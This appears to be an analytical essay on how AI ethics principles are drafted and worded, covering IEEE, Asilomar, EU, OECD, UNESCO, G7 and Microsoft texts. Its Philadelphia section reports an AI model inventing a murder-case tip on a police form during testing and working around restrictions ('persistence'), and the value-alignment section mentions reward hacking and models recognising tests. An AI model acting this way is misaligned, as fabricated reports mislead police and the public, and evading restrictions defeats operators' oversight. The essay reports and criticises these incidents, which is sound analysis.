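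The wording on misuse changed in the same way. The first two versions aimed to minimise risk, which a careful team can do, but the First Edition's headline dropped that aim. IEEE does not explain the change. A likely reason is that the earlier versions used questions, which cannot overcommit developers, so nobody had needed to think about limits, and the committee had little room to add them when it turned eight topics into one-line imperatives.

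### A conference vote: the Asilomar Principles

The Asilomar list took weeks or months to prepare and two and a half days to settle. According to the Future of Life Institute, the organisers first read reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and compiled a long list of views on how people should manage it. They then looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a set of principles. Before the conference, they surveyed the invitees and revised the list heavily in response to their suggested improvements and additions.

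At the conference, small breakout groups discussed the principles and wrote detailed comments. They proposed new principles, improved existing ones and, in several cases, produced competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all participants on every version. Each of the 23 principles in the final list had at least 90% support.

With a threshold that high, any 11 of 100 voters can veto a sentence, so the organisers have a strong reason to look for wording that the last few doubters will accept. Adding an exception is usually the easiest way. It wins over people who object to the strict version and seldom loses those who supported it, because they would rather have a weak principle on safety than none. The institute's account does not include the rejected versions, so readers cannot use it to check how often this happened.

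The principle on safety looks like a product of this kind of bargaining. It can be compared with the sentence that IEEE's committee had published a few weeks earlier:

- EAD version 1: "AI/AS must be verifiably safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime."
- Asilomar, principle 6: AI systems "should be safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime", but "verifiably so" only "where applicable and feasible".

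The EAD sentence makes verification part of the requirement, so a safe system does not meet it if its makers cannot demonstrate that safety. The Asilomar drafters split the requirement in two. Systems should be safe in every case, but people should be able to verify this only where verification is applicable and feasible. The drafters also changed "must" to "should".

That exception was broad in 2017. Engineers could prove that a small control program would never enter a dangerous state, but nobody could prove this for a large neural network driving a car through a city. Such a car should not have been on the road under the EAD sentence, but the Asilomar principle allowed it as long as it was safe. The public would then have to rely on the manufacturer's word or on test results that fell short of proof.

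The comparison favours EAD less when we consider where each sentence appears. IEEE's committee put its demand in a list of three "concerns" in the background text and did not repeat it among the candidate recommendations. The Asilomar sentence is one of 23 headline principles that thousands of people have signed. EAD's wording is stronger, but it may well have less effect because fewer people will read it.

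The two sentences share seven consecutive words, and the timing would have allowed one group to copy the other. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the conference, gave some support to this idea in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), where he called the list "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier proposals and named IEEE's among them. But neither he nor the institute traces the safety principle to a source, and the phrase could have come from a third document or from one of the people who worked on both projects. Influence in the other direction is on record, since IEEE included the Asilomar Principles among the reports it thanked in version 2.

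Lin, one of the participants, signed the principles despite doubts about their wording, because he thought they were heading in the right direction and that people could clarify them later. He asked "Who can object to the safety one?" but argued that safety is a matter of policy and social norms as well as engineering. He also questioned principle 21, under which efforts to reduce a risk must be "commensurate" with its expected impact. If a catastrophe is extremely unlikely but would affect everyone, he said, the calculation depends on whether "commensurate" refers to the probability, the damage or their product. Lin told Gizmodo, in remarks reproduced in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*, that the exercise was harder than most standard-setting because the field had "no cohesive identity". Anyone who can write code can work on AI, without the licences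 and shared training that doctors and lawyers have.

The result of a 90% vote also depends on who is invited to vote. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, criticise the conference for being invitation-only and for letting the people who build a technology define the terms on which the public discusses it. They place it in a tradition that began with two Asilomar conferences on genetic engineering, in 1973 and 1975. At the better-known 1975 conference, about 140 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists discussed laboratory safety and left wider social questions aside. Many of the original organisers returned for a workshop in 2000. The participants concluded that the format no longer suited new technologies, partly because opinion had become polarised and so many scientists now had commercial interests.

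Blue and Hogan find gaps in the wording that a broader group might have noticed. Principle 12 gives people rights over "the data they generate" but does not cover data that others collect about them. They also argue that the list as a whole promotes longtermism, the view that protecting the far future should be a leading priority. That seems overstated, since only five of the principles come under "Longer-term Issues" and most of the rest concern privacy, shared benefits, courts and research culture. Their point about the invitation list is stronger, because the vote measured agreement among guests the institute had chosen.

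### An appointed group: the EU's experts and the red lines

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked them for ethics guidelines. The group published a draft that December, naming EAD as a major source of inspiration, and the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines are the best-documented case of a drafting group removing strong language, mainly because one member was angry about the removal and talked about it.

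Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, told journalists that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define its "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the two men held several workshops and produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are.

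According to Metzinger, industry representatives then successfully pressed for the term to be removed. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text. The group wrote of "concerns" and of "tensions" between principles, and said developers should weigh the principles against each other and record the trade-offs they make. Metzinger (2019) complained in *AI at the service of society*, a set of slides from March of that year, that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated" and that their concrete recommendations had no real normative substance.

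The change affects what a developer may build. Under a red line, a company that wants to build a citizen-scoring system knows from the outset that it can't. If scoring is only a concern, the company can assess the benefits, write down why it thinks they outweigh the harm, and build the system while fully complying with the guidelines.

Companies held 23 of the 52 seats, and companies and their trade associations together held 26, or half. The members also included four ethics specialists and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, supports Metzinger's account and names Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association Digitaleurope, as the person who made sure that "red lines" was removed.

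Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta, so the case for the deletion has to come mostly from the guidelines themselves. The guidelines still discuss all four red lines, now as "critical concerns." The group also wrote that some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and that nobody may balance them against other interests. The claim that everything became negotiable is therefore too strong, though it is much harder to test a product against human dignity than against a ban on citizen scoring.

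There is also a reasonable argument that a voluntary document is the wrong place for prohibitions. A company that has decided to break one will simply not adopt the guidelines, and only a legislature can stop it. The group had a second task, to advise the Commission on regulation, where bans would have made more sense. The trouble is that this argument only works for people who want the legislation. According to Klöver and Fanta, Digitaleurope saw little need for stricter laws either. (The AI Act of 2024 does prohibit social scoring and, with exceptions, the police use of live facial recognition in public places.)

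Academics, as well as industry, had text deleted. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, including the risk that machines could one day become conscious or escape human control. The ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. It was reduced to a footnote in which "some of us" consider such risks possible and "many others" think them unrealistic. The two academics could get the section removed because the group needed their names on the document. Companies had similar power because the guidelines depended on their cooperation.

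Most of these accounts of the drafting come from people whose proposals were rejected. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, endorses Metzinger's complaint about "ethical white-washing", but he had helped Metzinger prepare some text for the guidelines, and none of it was included. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also the best text on the subject anywhere in the world. Klöver and Fanta agree that the guidelines are unusually concrete. For example, the guidelines say developers should assess how a system might affect fundamental rights before they start to build it. Industry members, who made up half the committee, kept out a list of things that companies should never build, but the guidelines still include detailed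 instructions about procedure.

### Governments by consensus

Governments negotiate these texts line by line, and they normally adopt them only when no participant objects. Three international documents show what comes out.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in May 2019, and 42 countries signed up to it. Its principles address "AI actors", meaning everyone with an active role in a system's life cycle, including those who deploy and operate it. The principles use the verb "should", as in the statement that AI actors "should respect the rule of law, human rights" and democratic values. On human rights, this demands less than EAD did in the same year and is close to what the UN expects of companies.

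The OECD's qualifiers are more careful than those in the other texts. AI actors should be accountable "based on their roles, the context, and consistent with the state of the art". Systems should be safe in normal use and in "foreseeable use or misuse", so that they do not pose "unreasonable" risks. An outsider can test limits like these more easily than "where applicable and feasible". When the governments revised the text in May 2024, they added that mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", for people to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

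UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) had to satisfy 193 member states, including China and Russia. It addresses both member states and AI actors, often in the same sentence: they "should respect, protect and promote human rights". "Protect" and "promote" are less odd here than in EAD because the addressees include states.

The UNESCO text contains a red line that is surprisingly blunt for a document agreed by so many governments: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." All of UNESCO's members accepted it in 2021, two years after 52 European experts could not keep such a line in their guidelines. Governments probably found it easier to accept because it committed them to so little. The sentence does not say who should refrain, and the drafters left "mass surveillance" undefined, so a government that watches its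 population closely can maintain that its own programme is something else. No court can overrule that claim. The European experts were writing for companies with products to sell and a Commission that might soon legislate, so every word of their guidelines was likely to have practical consequences.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* (2023), by contrast, applies only to organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. It gives them eleven actions in the imperative, beginning with "Take appropriate measures" to identify, evaluate and reduce risks. This wording makes clear who has to act, but the code is voluntary and "appropriate" lets the organisations decide how much to do. The code uses "must" only for governments, which "must abide by" their obligations under human rights law, while companies' activities "should be in line with" international frameworks.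 This follows the convention of the standards bodies, which use "must" for duties that already exist elsewhere.

Governments may still reject a statement with general wording. At the Paris summit in February 2025, dozens of governments, including China and India, endorsed a statement calling for AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

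### A company alone

A company that writes its own principles does not have to win a vote on them, so it can rank them by priority, which none of the groups above managed to do.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which covers the company's own models. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a report in THE Journal, the code puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and they must fail a task if they can complete it only by working around the rules.

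The ranking settles cases that a plain list leaves open. If a user asks an AI agent to finish a data transfer overnight and a permission setting blocks it, EAD's principles on effectiveness and misuse both apply but support different actions. Under Microsoft's draft, the agent stops, and the user finds the job unfinished in the morning. Some customers will dislike that. A company can decide to accept their annoyance, whereas a conference that required 90% support would probably struggle to agree on a complete ranking of 23 principles.

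The code is also unusual in placing duties on the models, as Asimov's laws did with robots. The British group of 2010 rejected that approach because only people can be responsible. Microsoft has a practical reason for it, since developers can use such a text to train or test a model. But a model that breaks the code can't be held to account, and Microsoft has the duty to make it comply whether or not the sentence mentions the company.

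Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published, and it plans to use a revised version to guide its development work from 2027. A company that writes its own principles can also easily change them without anyone else's consent, and other companies have withdrawn pledges this way.

### Why broad agreement favours general wording

| Text | Who could block a sentence | Who has to act, and the verb | Typical result |
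|---|---|---|---|
| EAD First Edition | Committees, then IEEE's reviewers | Creators, operators or nobody; "shall" | Ambitious headlines, milder text below |
| Asilomar Principles | Just over 10% of the participants | Mostly nobody; "should" | Short sentences with exceptions |
| EU expert guidelines | Members whose departure would hurt | Developers, deployers and users; "should" | Detailed procedures, no red lines |
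| OECD, UNESCO and G7 texts | In practice, any government | AI actors, states or developers; mostly "should" | Named addressees, flexible terms |
| Microsoft's draft code | Microsoft | The company's models; "must" | Ranked duties that one firm can change |

Most of these rows involve what the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he pointed out that people often agree on one level while disagreeing on another. Judges can agree that a particular defendant should win but disagree about why. People can also accept a general principle, such as that murder is wrong, while disagreeing about whether it covers a case such as abortion. Sunstein was mostly interested in the judges, and thought their habit of avoiding grand theory was healthy. Principle sets are usually agreements of the second kind, in which people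 agree on the general statement.

Adding detail to a principle can quickly reduce support for it. If everyone at a conference accepts a general principle, 95% of them accept each detail added to it, and their objections are independent, then two details leave about 90% in favour (0.95 × 0.95). That is just enough for the principle to pass at Asilomar. A third detail reduces support to 86%, and the principle fails. Real objections overlap, so support would fall more slowly, but each detail still gives somebody a new reason to vote no. The experts in Brussels had the same difficulty. None of them objected to respect for human dignity, but some objected to a ban on citizen scoring, which one might think follows from it.

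Asilomar's principle 19 states that "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". The Future of Life Institute asked two computer scientists who had signed the principles what they thought of it, and their responses differed. Roman Yampolskiy took it to mean that researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that. Dan Weld also agreed with the sentence, since scientists should not make unjustified assumptions about anything, but it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming soon. He thought this a distraction from job losses and from terrorists misusing the technology. The two would give a funding agency opposite advice on how to spend its budget under the principle.

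## What does the responsibility principle ask of designers?

Nearly everyone who drafts AI principles agrees that somebody should answer for what a system does. The Asilomar Principles and EAD each have a principle on this, but neither requires much of designers. The Asilomar principle describes the position designers are in. The EAD principle calls for an explanation of each decision and leaves legislators, courts and people it doesn't name to do most of the work of assigning responsibility.

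### Asilomar's principle 9

Under principle 9, the designers and builders of advanced AI "are stakeholders in the moral implications" of its "use, misuse, and actions", with "a responsibility and opportunity to shape those implications".

The main verb of the responsibility principle is "are". This principle is the only one of the 23 on the Future of Life Institute's list that contains neither "should" nor "must". It gives designers a status, much as "parents are their children's guardians" does for parents, and readers have to work out what follows from it.

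A stakeholder is usually anyone with an interest in how something turns out. A factory's stakeholders, for example, include its customers, staff and neighbors. Calling designers stakeholders therefore includes them in a large group without giving them a greater share of responsibility than anyone else in it.

Principle 9 covers both what people do with a system (its "use" and "misuse") and what the system does itself (its "actions"). A designer therefore can't escape the principle by pointing out that a customer abused the product, or that nobody told the machine to behave as it did.

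The second half of the principle is weaker. People can be responsible for something that has already gone wrong or for a job they still have to do, and "a responsibility to shape" is the second kind. It covers what designers do beforehand and leaves out explaining or repairing anything afterwards. The principle also calls shaping an "opportunity", which nobody can breach. "Shape" doesn't specify a direction, so an engineer who made a surveillance camera more intrusive would also be shaping its moral implications. The drafters obviously meant improvement. In its account of the conference, the Future of Life Institute used the same phrase about the whole AI community and ended it with "for the best", but the principle omits those words.

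It isn't obvious what would count as breaking principle 9. Any specific complaint, such as that a company released a system without testing it, depends on a standard from outside the principle. A designer who never considered the consequences would presumably fall short, but the principle doesn't specify how much thought is enough.

Conn (2017), in *Susan Schneider Interview*, quoted the principle to the philosopher Susan Schneider with "obligation and responsibility" instead of the official "responsibility and opportunity". "Obligation" would have been firmer than "opportunity", since people can fail to meet an obligation, but designers would still have been obliged only to "shape" something. Schneider had no objection to the principle, but she expected trouble "getting people to internalize" it. Asked about implementation, she said she hadn't "the slightest idea" how anyone would achieve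 it worldwide.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, the computer scientist Dan Weld said that the principle on arms races lacked "any operational form", because each side could blame the other. His objection applies equally to principle 9, because the designer, the customer and the person who misuses the product all have a stake, and each can blame the other two.

Principle 9 still has some use as a statement of designers' standing. An engineer who wants two more weeks of testing can quote it to a manager who thinks that consequences are the legal department's problem. It should establish that she is entitled to raise the matter, though it doesn't guarantee her the extra time.

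### From "Responsibility" to an "unambiguous rationale"

Version 1 of EAD still called its principle "Responsibility". In the principle's background text, IEEE wanted manufacturers to provide "programmatic-level accountability", or proof of why a system operates in certain ways, to help settle legal questions of culpability.

The First Edition's headline, under the new title "Accountability", is that systems "shall be created and operated to provide an unambiguous rationale" for their decisions. This requirement probably grew out of the earlier demand for proof, which no longer appears in the background. IEEE left accountability itself in the background, where it now wrote that manufacturers "must be accountable" and that it should be possible, if necessary, to divide culpability among creators and operators.

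The executive summary's version of the headline covers "all" decisions, a word missing from the chapter's version that could add a lot of work for developers. If a driverless car adjusts its steering ten times a second, it makes 36,000 decisions in an hour's drive, and under the summary's wording its makers need a rationale for every one. Under the chapter's wording, they could reasonably argue that they need a rationale for braking for a pedestrian but not for a steering correction of half a degree.

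Even if there were a rationale for all 36,000, the makers would not necessarily be accountable for any of them. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application because the applicant's income is £400 below the threshold, and tells her so. If the bank has recorded her income wrongly and nobody there has the job of correcting it, she knows exactly why she was turned down but can do nothing about it.

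Accountability can also exist without a rationale. A railway company can apologise for a derailment, compensate the passengers and replace the track before its engineers have found the cause. This is a difficulty for EAD, whose background text treats transparency as a precondition even for partial accountability. Transparency is needed to explain an accident, but not to compensate the injured passengers, who mainly need to know whose train it was.

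A reason can also be "unambiguous" but incorrect, so the headline would allow a system to give a clear reason that had nothing to do with how it reached its decision. As worded, the headline fits more naturally under Principle 5, on transparency, than under a title about who is responsible for harm.

### Who has to act on the recommendations

Four recommendations follow the headline. Designers have something to do under two of them.

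Legislatures and courts should clarify responsibility, culpability, liability and accountability, so that manufacturers and users understand their rights and obligations. In version 1, they were to do this "during" development and deployment. The First Edition changed "during" to "prior to" and added "where possible". Legislatures can try to act that early, but courts mostly can't, because they normally rule on disputes that have already happened, and those usually arise after deployment. A developer can only help carry out this recommendation by lobbying for it.

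**Cultural norms.** Designers and developers should remain aware of the different cultural norms among a system's users and take them into account. Version 1 included the qualifier "when relevant", which the committee later removed. This is the only recommendation that applies to designers and developers alone, and it has little to do with responsibility for harm. It covers only users, so it leaves out the norms of other people the system affects, such as a pedestrian knocked over by a delivery robot.

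The committee recommended "multi-stakeholder ecosystems" to help establish norms where the technology is too new to have any. These norms can mature into best practices and laws. The committee listed insurers, engineers, lawyers and law enforcement among the participants, and added investors and users in the First Edition. It did not specify who should set up the ecosystems. It cited Sciencewise, a British centre that organises public discussion of science policy, as an example of good practice.

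**A register.** The register of who is legally responsible for each system would also hold the system's main parameters, which creators and operators should enter:

- the system's intended use
- its training data, and the environment for training, where these exist
- its sensors and other sources of real-world data
- its algorithms
- its process graphs
- the features of its model
- its user interfaces
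- its actuators and other outputs
- its optimisation goals, loss functions and reward functions

The register is the most concrete part of Principle 6, and its last item, the loss or reward function, may be the most valuable. A loss function measures how wrong a system's output is, and training tries to make it as small as possible. A reward function is a score that the system learns to make as large as possible. These functions show what the developers trained the system to do, which may differ from the intended use listed at the top of the register. If a delivery robot's intended use is "safe delivery of parcels" but its reward function counts only parcels per hour, that mismatch is a good place to start investigating a collision.

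The register exists to identify who is legally responsible, but oddly, none of the nine listed items is a name. Presumably whoever fills in an entry also signs it, and the committee meant the list as a set of examples, but the name would have been worth listing. The committee also left open who may read the entries and whether a company has to update them when it retrains the system. In version 1, "producers/users" were to create the register. The First Edition added a statement of purpose but no longer specified who should create it.

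A designer could follow all of this by considering users' cultures and filling in a form, without having to investigate an accident, explain it to the victim or pay for anything.

### Moral responsibility, accountability and liability

Drafters often use these words as if they meant the same thing. EAD's recommendation to legislatures and courts lists three of them alongside "culpability" without defining any of them.

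Moral responsibility means deserving blame or credit for something. It usually depends on what people knew and could control, and it exists whether or not anyone enforces it. Accountability is an obligation to explain a system's conduct to someone entitled to demand an explanation, and to accept the consequences. Liability means being legally required to pay compensation or face punishment, and the law sometimes imposes it on people who did nothing wrong.

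Blame, accountability and liability can fall on different people after a single accident. If a warehouse robot injures a worker because an engineer, under pressure from his manager, skipped a test, the engineer and the manager deserve the blame. The company's head of safety had never heard of the test, but she is accountable because she has to explain the accident to an inspector and may lose her job over it. The company is liable, and its insurer pays.

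Principle 9 deals only with moral responsibility, as does the agreement to police themselves that the heads of leading AI companies signed in September 2026. President Trump described the agreement as "morally binding", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). If it is only morally binding, a company that breaks it will deserve criticism, but an injured person could not use it to claim damages.

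### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think there may be nobody to blame for what certain machines do. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which IEEE lists as further reading under Principle 6.

Matthias starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it to a reasonable degree. This view fits traditional machines well. A manufacturer knows what its lawnmower will do, so it is responsible for defects, while an owner who ignores the manual is responsible for the consequences. A learning machine, however, changes its behaviour with experience. Nobody writes the rules it ends up following, and neither the manufacturer nor the operator can, even in principle, predict everything it will do. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to hold either of them responsible for behaviour they could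 not predict. The machine is not a suitable candidate for blame either, which leaves a gap in responsibility. Society must either give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility will not cover them.

The usual reply is that responsibility stays with the people who designed the machine and those who delegated a task to it. The British robotics group's second rule, that humans are the responsible agents, expresses the same view. On its own, the rule only asserts what Matthias denies. The argument behind it has to be that people can be responsible for an outcome they couldn't control if they had control over the decision to risk it. We blame a farmer who burns stubble on a windy day, even though he can't predict which of his neighbours' barns will catch fire, because he chose to light a fire he couldn't control. In the same way, developers choose to train a system whose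 behaviour they can't fully predict, and they choose what to give it access to.

This is convincing when the developers were careless, but less so when they tested the system thoroughly, restricted it sensibly and a freak accident still happened. Nobody then deserves much blame, and Matthias is right that there is a gap. But people already live with blameless accidents, and the law has ways of paying for them. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, whose 2015 paper on driverless cars is also on EAD's reading list, suggested that users of these cars could share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance. Each user helps create the risk, even if none of them could have prevented a particular crash. This scheme closes the gap in liability, and the small gap in blame that remains seems tolerable.

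EAD also leans towards keeping responsibility with people. Its executive summary says that autonomous systems should come under property law, which makes them things people own rather than parties that could take the blame. It also calls on governments and industry to identify decisions that nobody should ever delegate to a machine. Asilomar's principle 16, under which humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions", has a similar effect, since a person who makes that choice can be asked to defend it.

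### A false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, reported an invented sighting in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Its message began, "I may have information regarding this case." It claimed to recall seeing a person who matched the description near the street named on the page, and offered to be contacted.

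Anthropic was testing Claude by having it think up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. As ABC News reported, the company had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not told Claude to avoid forms. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the tip never reached police, who later found it marked as spam in the website's records.

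Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published an account two days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the incident and several other cases as having had "minimal real-world impact".

Here is what each wording would have required:

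| Wording | Who had to act | What they had to do | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, principle 9 | Claude's designers and builders | Shape the moral implications of its actions | No date |
| EAD, Principle 6 headline | Nobody named | Make Claude able to give a clear reason for sending the tip | No date |
| EAD, clarifying the law | Legislatures and courts | Settle who is liable when a machine makes a false statement | Before development, "where possible" |
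| EAD, cultural norms | Designers and developers | Consider the norms of Claude's users | Continuously |
| EAD, new norms | Nobody named | Set up a forum to agree norms for such tests | No date |
| EAD, register | Anthropic, as creator and operator | Register Claude's intended use, training data, reward functions and so on | No date |
| Principles of Robotics, rules 2 and 5 | Humans in general | Make it possible to find out who is responsible for Claude | No date |

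Only one row has anything like a deadline, and it applies to public authorities.

Anthropic does fairly well against principle 9, assuming that a model from its smaller and cheaper range counts as "advanced". Its instructions to Claude and the steps it took afterwards were both attempts to shape what the model did. Fortune reports that the company was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a further restriction. But Anthropic would have satisfied principle 9 equally well if it had done all of this without telling the police.

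The rationale in EAD's headline would have done little to help. Claude could have explained truthfully and unambiguously that its task was to make up tasks on webpages and complete them, but the police would still have had a false statement on file.

The register looks more promising because it is supposed to identify the people responsible for a system, but it only works if someone knows which system to look up. The tip appeared to come from a member of the public, and nothing about it indicated Claude's involvement. The British group wanted a register of robots like the one for cars, but cars also carry number plates. A register of AI systems needs something similar, such as a rule that an AI agent must identify itself when it fills in a form. EAD's recommendation doesn't include such a rule.

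None of the wordings deals with the delay, which annoyed the police most. Anthropic took 72 days to notice what Claude had done, and then another nine to tell the city. A duty to report incidents promptly would have shortened only the nine days. For comparison, European data protection law normally gives a company 72 hours to notify the regulator once it learns of a breach of personal data. To shorten the 72 days, Anthropic would have needed a duty to monitor what its models did on other people's websites.

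Matthias's argument explains some of this case but not the important part. No one at Anthropic could have predicted that message about that murder, but anyone could have predicted that a model inventing tasks on random webpages would eventually fill in a form, since that is one of the main uses of webpages. Anthropic says one of the four kinds of behaviour it found was "Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website" that it should have left alone. This wording attributes the act to Claude, but the people who wrote the instructions had left forms out. Fortune quotes the company's explanation that most of the incidents involved "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That doesn't fit the tip very well, because there was no restriction on forms to work around, unless inventing evidence in a murder case counts as "destructive". It arguably does, and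 a person given the same instructions would have known better.

Moral responsibility therefore lies with Anthropic, which was careless in a fairly ordinary way. The company was also accountable in practice, since it published an explanation and its representatives met police officials, as *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports. It deserves some credit for doing so voluntarily, because the tip was in a spam folder and the police might never have found it. Liability is harder to establish. Laws against false reports commonly apply to people who know the report is false, but Claude is not a legal person, and Anthropic says it did not discover the tip until September.

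The police department's response was better drafted than any of the principles. The department said technology companies "must take all appropriate steps necessary" to stop their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. This specifies who must act and what they must prevent, and although "appropriate" leaves room for argument, Anthropic plainly hadn't taken one obvious step. The statement also covers a case that Asilomar's principle 9 misses, because that principle applies only to designers and builders. If a customer had bought access to Claude and run the experiment with the same instructions, most of the carelessness would have been the customer's.

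## What does the value alignment principle ask for?

Asilomar's principle 9 gives designers a stake in what their systems do. Under principle 10, designers should give "highly autonomous" AI systems "goals and behaviors" that "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation".

The value alignment principle is one of the most demanding on the list. Unlike principle 6, on safety, it makes no exception when verification isn't feasible, so a driverless car that nobody can prove safe would still need assured alignment with human values.

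The word "can" weakens the demand a little. IEEE's standards use it to mean capability, and in that sense a system would meet the principle if somebody could check its values, even if nobody did. The drafters presumably wanted the checking done as well.

### The five terms, and what signatories thought of them

In *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?*, Conn (2017) interviewed researchers who had signed the principles. Most agreed with the idea of principle 10, but some wanted it worded differently.

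The principle covers "highly autonomous" systems, but the list doesn't say how autonomous a system must be to count. To tell whether it applies, a developer would have to show how much the system does before a person checks its work. An AI agent that works overnight on a company's servers clearly counts. A program that scores loan applications for a bank clerk to approve probably doesn't, even if the clerk approves every score without looking. The computer scientist Toby Walsh wanted to "wordsmith away the 'high'", because he thought even a slightly autonomous system should be aligned. Francesca Rossi, then at IBM, wanted to cover systems that leave the final decision to a person, which would include the loan program.

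"Goals and behaviors" need different kinds of evidence. A developer can show behaviour with logs and test results, but has to infer a goal. Stuart Russell, who helped to pioneer the idea of value alignment, compares the problem of specifying a goal to the story of King Midas, who was granted his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives a real example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Researchers trained an AI to maximise its score, and it went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. That wrong goal was easy to spot, but a developer would have more trouble with a system that behaves well in every test for the wrong reason, such as having learned to recognise tests.

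To show alignment with "human values", a developer would have to write down some values and defend the choice. Stefano Ermon of Stanford told Conn that choosing the values was the real challenge, because people from different cultures and backgrounds disagree widely about what they are. Rossi was more hopeful and thought research could show how to get from "these values that we all agree on" to a working system.

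Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, thought "assured" might be too strong. He said some human values are innate, and people may not be able to pass them on to a machine through data or even describe them. He suggested something like "we'll do our best". To assure alignment, a developer needs evidence good enough to justify an outsider's confidence in the result. Under Bengio's wording, the developer would need only evidence of effort, so a company that tried hard and failed would still comply.

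Finally, because the principle applies "throughout their operation", evidence of alignment can go out of date. A test before release shows how a system behaved at the time, so the developer would have to retest it after every update and monitor it in use. Roman Yampolskiy pointed out that even the values people agree on change with time, so a system could fall out of alignment without changing at all. Anca Dragan, who works on robots at Berkeley, thinks systems should stay uncertain about their objectives and treat people's behavior as evidence of what they want. That would help with changing values but make assurance harder, because a developer can't test in advance what the system will learn later.

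### IEEE's alternative: the norms of one community

Rossi's optimism contrasts with the position of the committee she co-chaired, which wrote EAD's chapter on embedding values and by 2019 had largely given up on encoding values directly. IEEE explains that values are such a complicated concept that it is hard to imagine a program with a component for "fairness" or "security". It thought norms were a more realistic target, because they are visible in people's behaviour and engineers can express them as obligations and prohibitions. For example, a robot can follow the norm "Do not stand too close to people" once somebody has measured what distance counts as too close.

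The committee asked designers to identify the norms of the community where the system will work, implement them, and evaluate whether the system follows them. It considered a universal set of norms unrealistic. A community could be a country, a company or a single nursing home, and different machines in the same home might need different norms. Designers should use proper field research and make sure that the results represent vulnerable groups as well as the dominant one.

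Norms change, so the system or its designers have to keep the norms it follows up to date. The committee suggested that a system could watch for changes in how people behave, ask when it is unsure, accept instruction and respond to complaints. It also wanted designers to consult the community about changes. If residents on one corridor of a nursing home start leaving their doors open, a care robot that has learned to knock before entering shouldn't assume, without asking, that they no longer want privacy.

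Norms also conflict. In the committee's example, a racist user wants the system to use derogatory language about certain groups. The system should refuse, because the community's norms override the user's preferences, and human rights in turn limit the community's norms. The committee wrote that a community that is itself racist "may have to be persuaded", perhaps through democratic processes, which the committee did not describe.

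A developer can do most of this, since a team can interview the residents and staff of one nursing home, though not all of humanity. The approach works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, which a nursing home, a law firm and a teenager might all use, because its users don't form a community with the "clear delineation" the committee wanted.

EAD gives detailed advice for a care robot but much less for the kind of system that principle 10's drafters probably had in mind. A planned chapter on general AI and superintelligence might have covered such systems, but it did not appear in the First Edition.

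The two texts also differ on failure. IEEE's committee thought people should treat failures of a machine's moral reasoning as inevitable, and it wanted designers to plan for them. Principle 10, by contrast, calls for confidence that a system will stay aligned.

### Whose values?

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, quotes principle 10 in his 2020 paper and asks whether "values" is even the right word. Other researchers have written about aligning AI with a user's intentions or with what people really desire. Gabriel separates six possible targets, and they can lead to quite different conduct. Suppose a man tells an AI assistant to book him the cheapest flight to Rome:

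- Instructions: it books the cheapest ticket, which has a 19-hour stopover.
- Intentions: it books a cheap flight at a sensible hour, because that is what he meant.
- Revealed preferences: it pays extra for legroom, because he always has before.
- Ideal preferences: it avoids an airline that is about to go bankrupt, as he would if he knew.
- Interests: it suggests waiting, because he has just had surgery and flying would be bad for him.
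- Values: it considers what is morally right, including the effect on other people.

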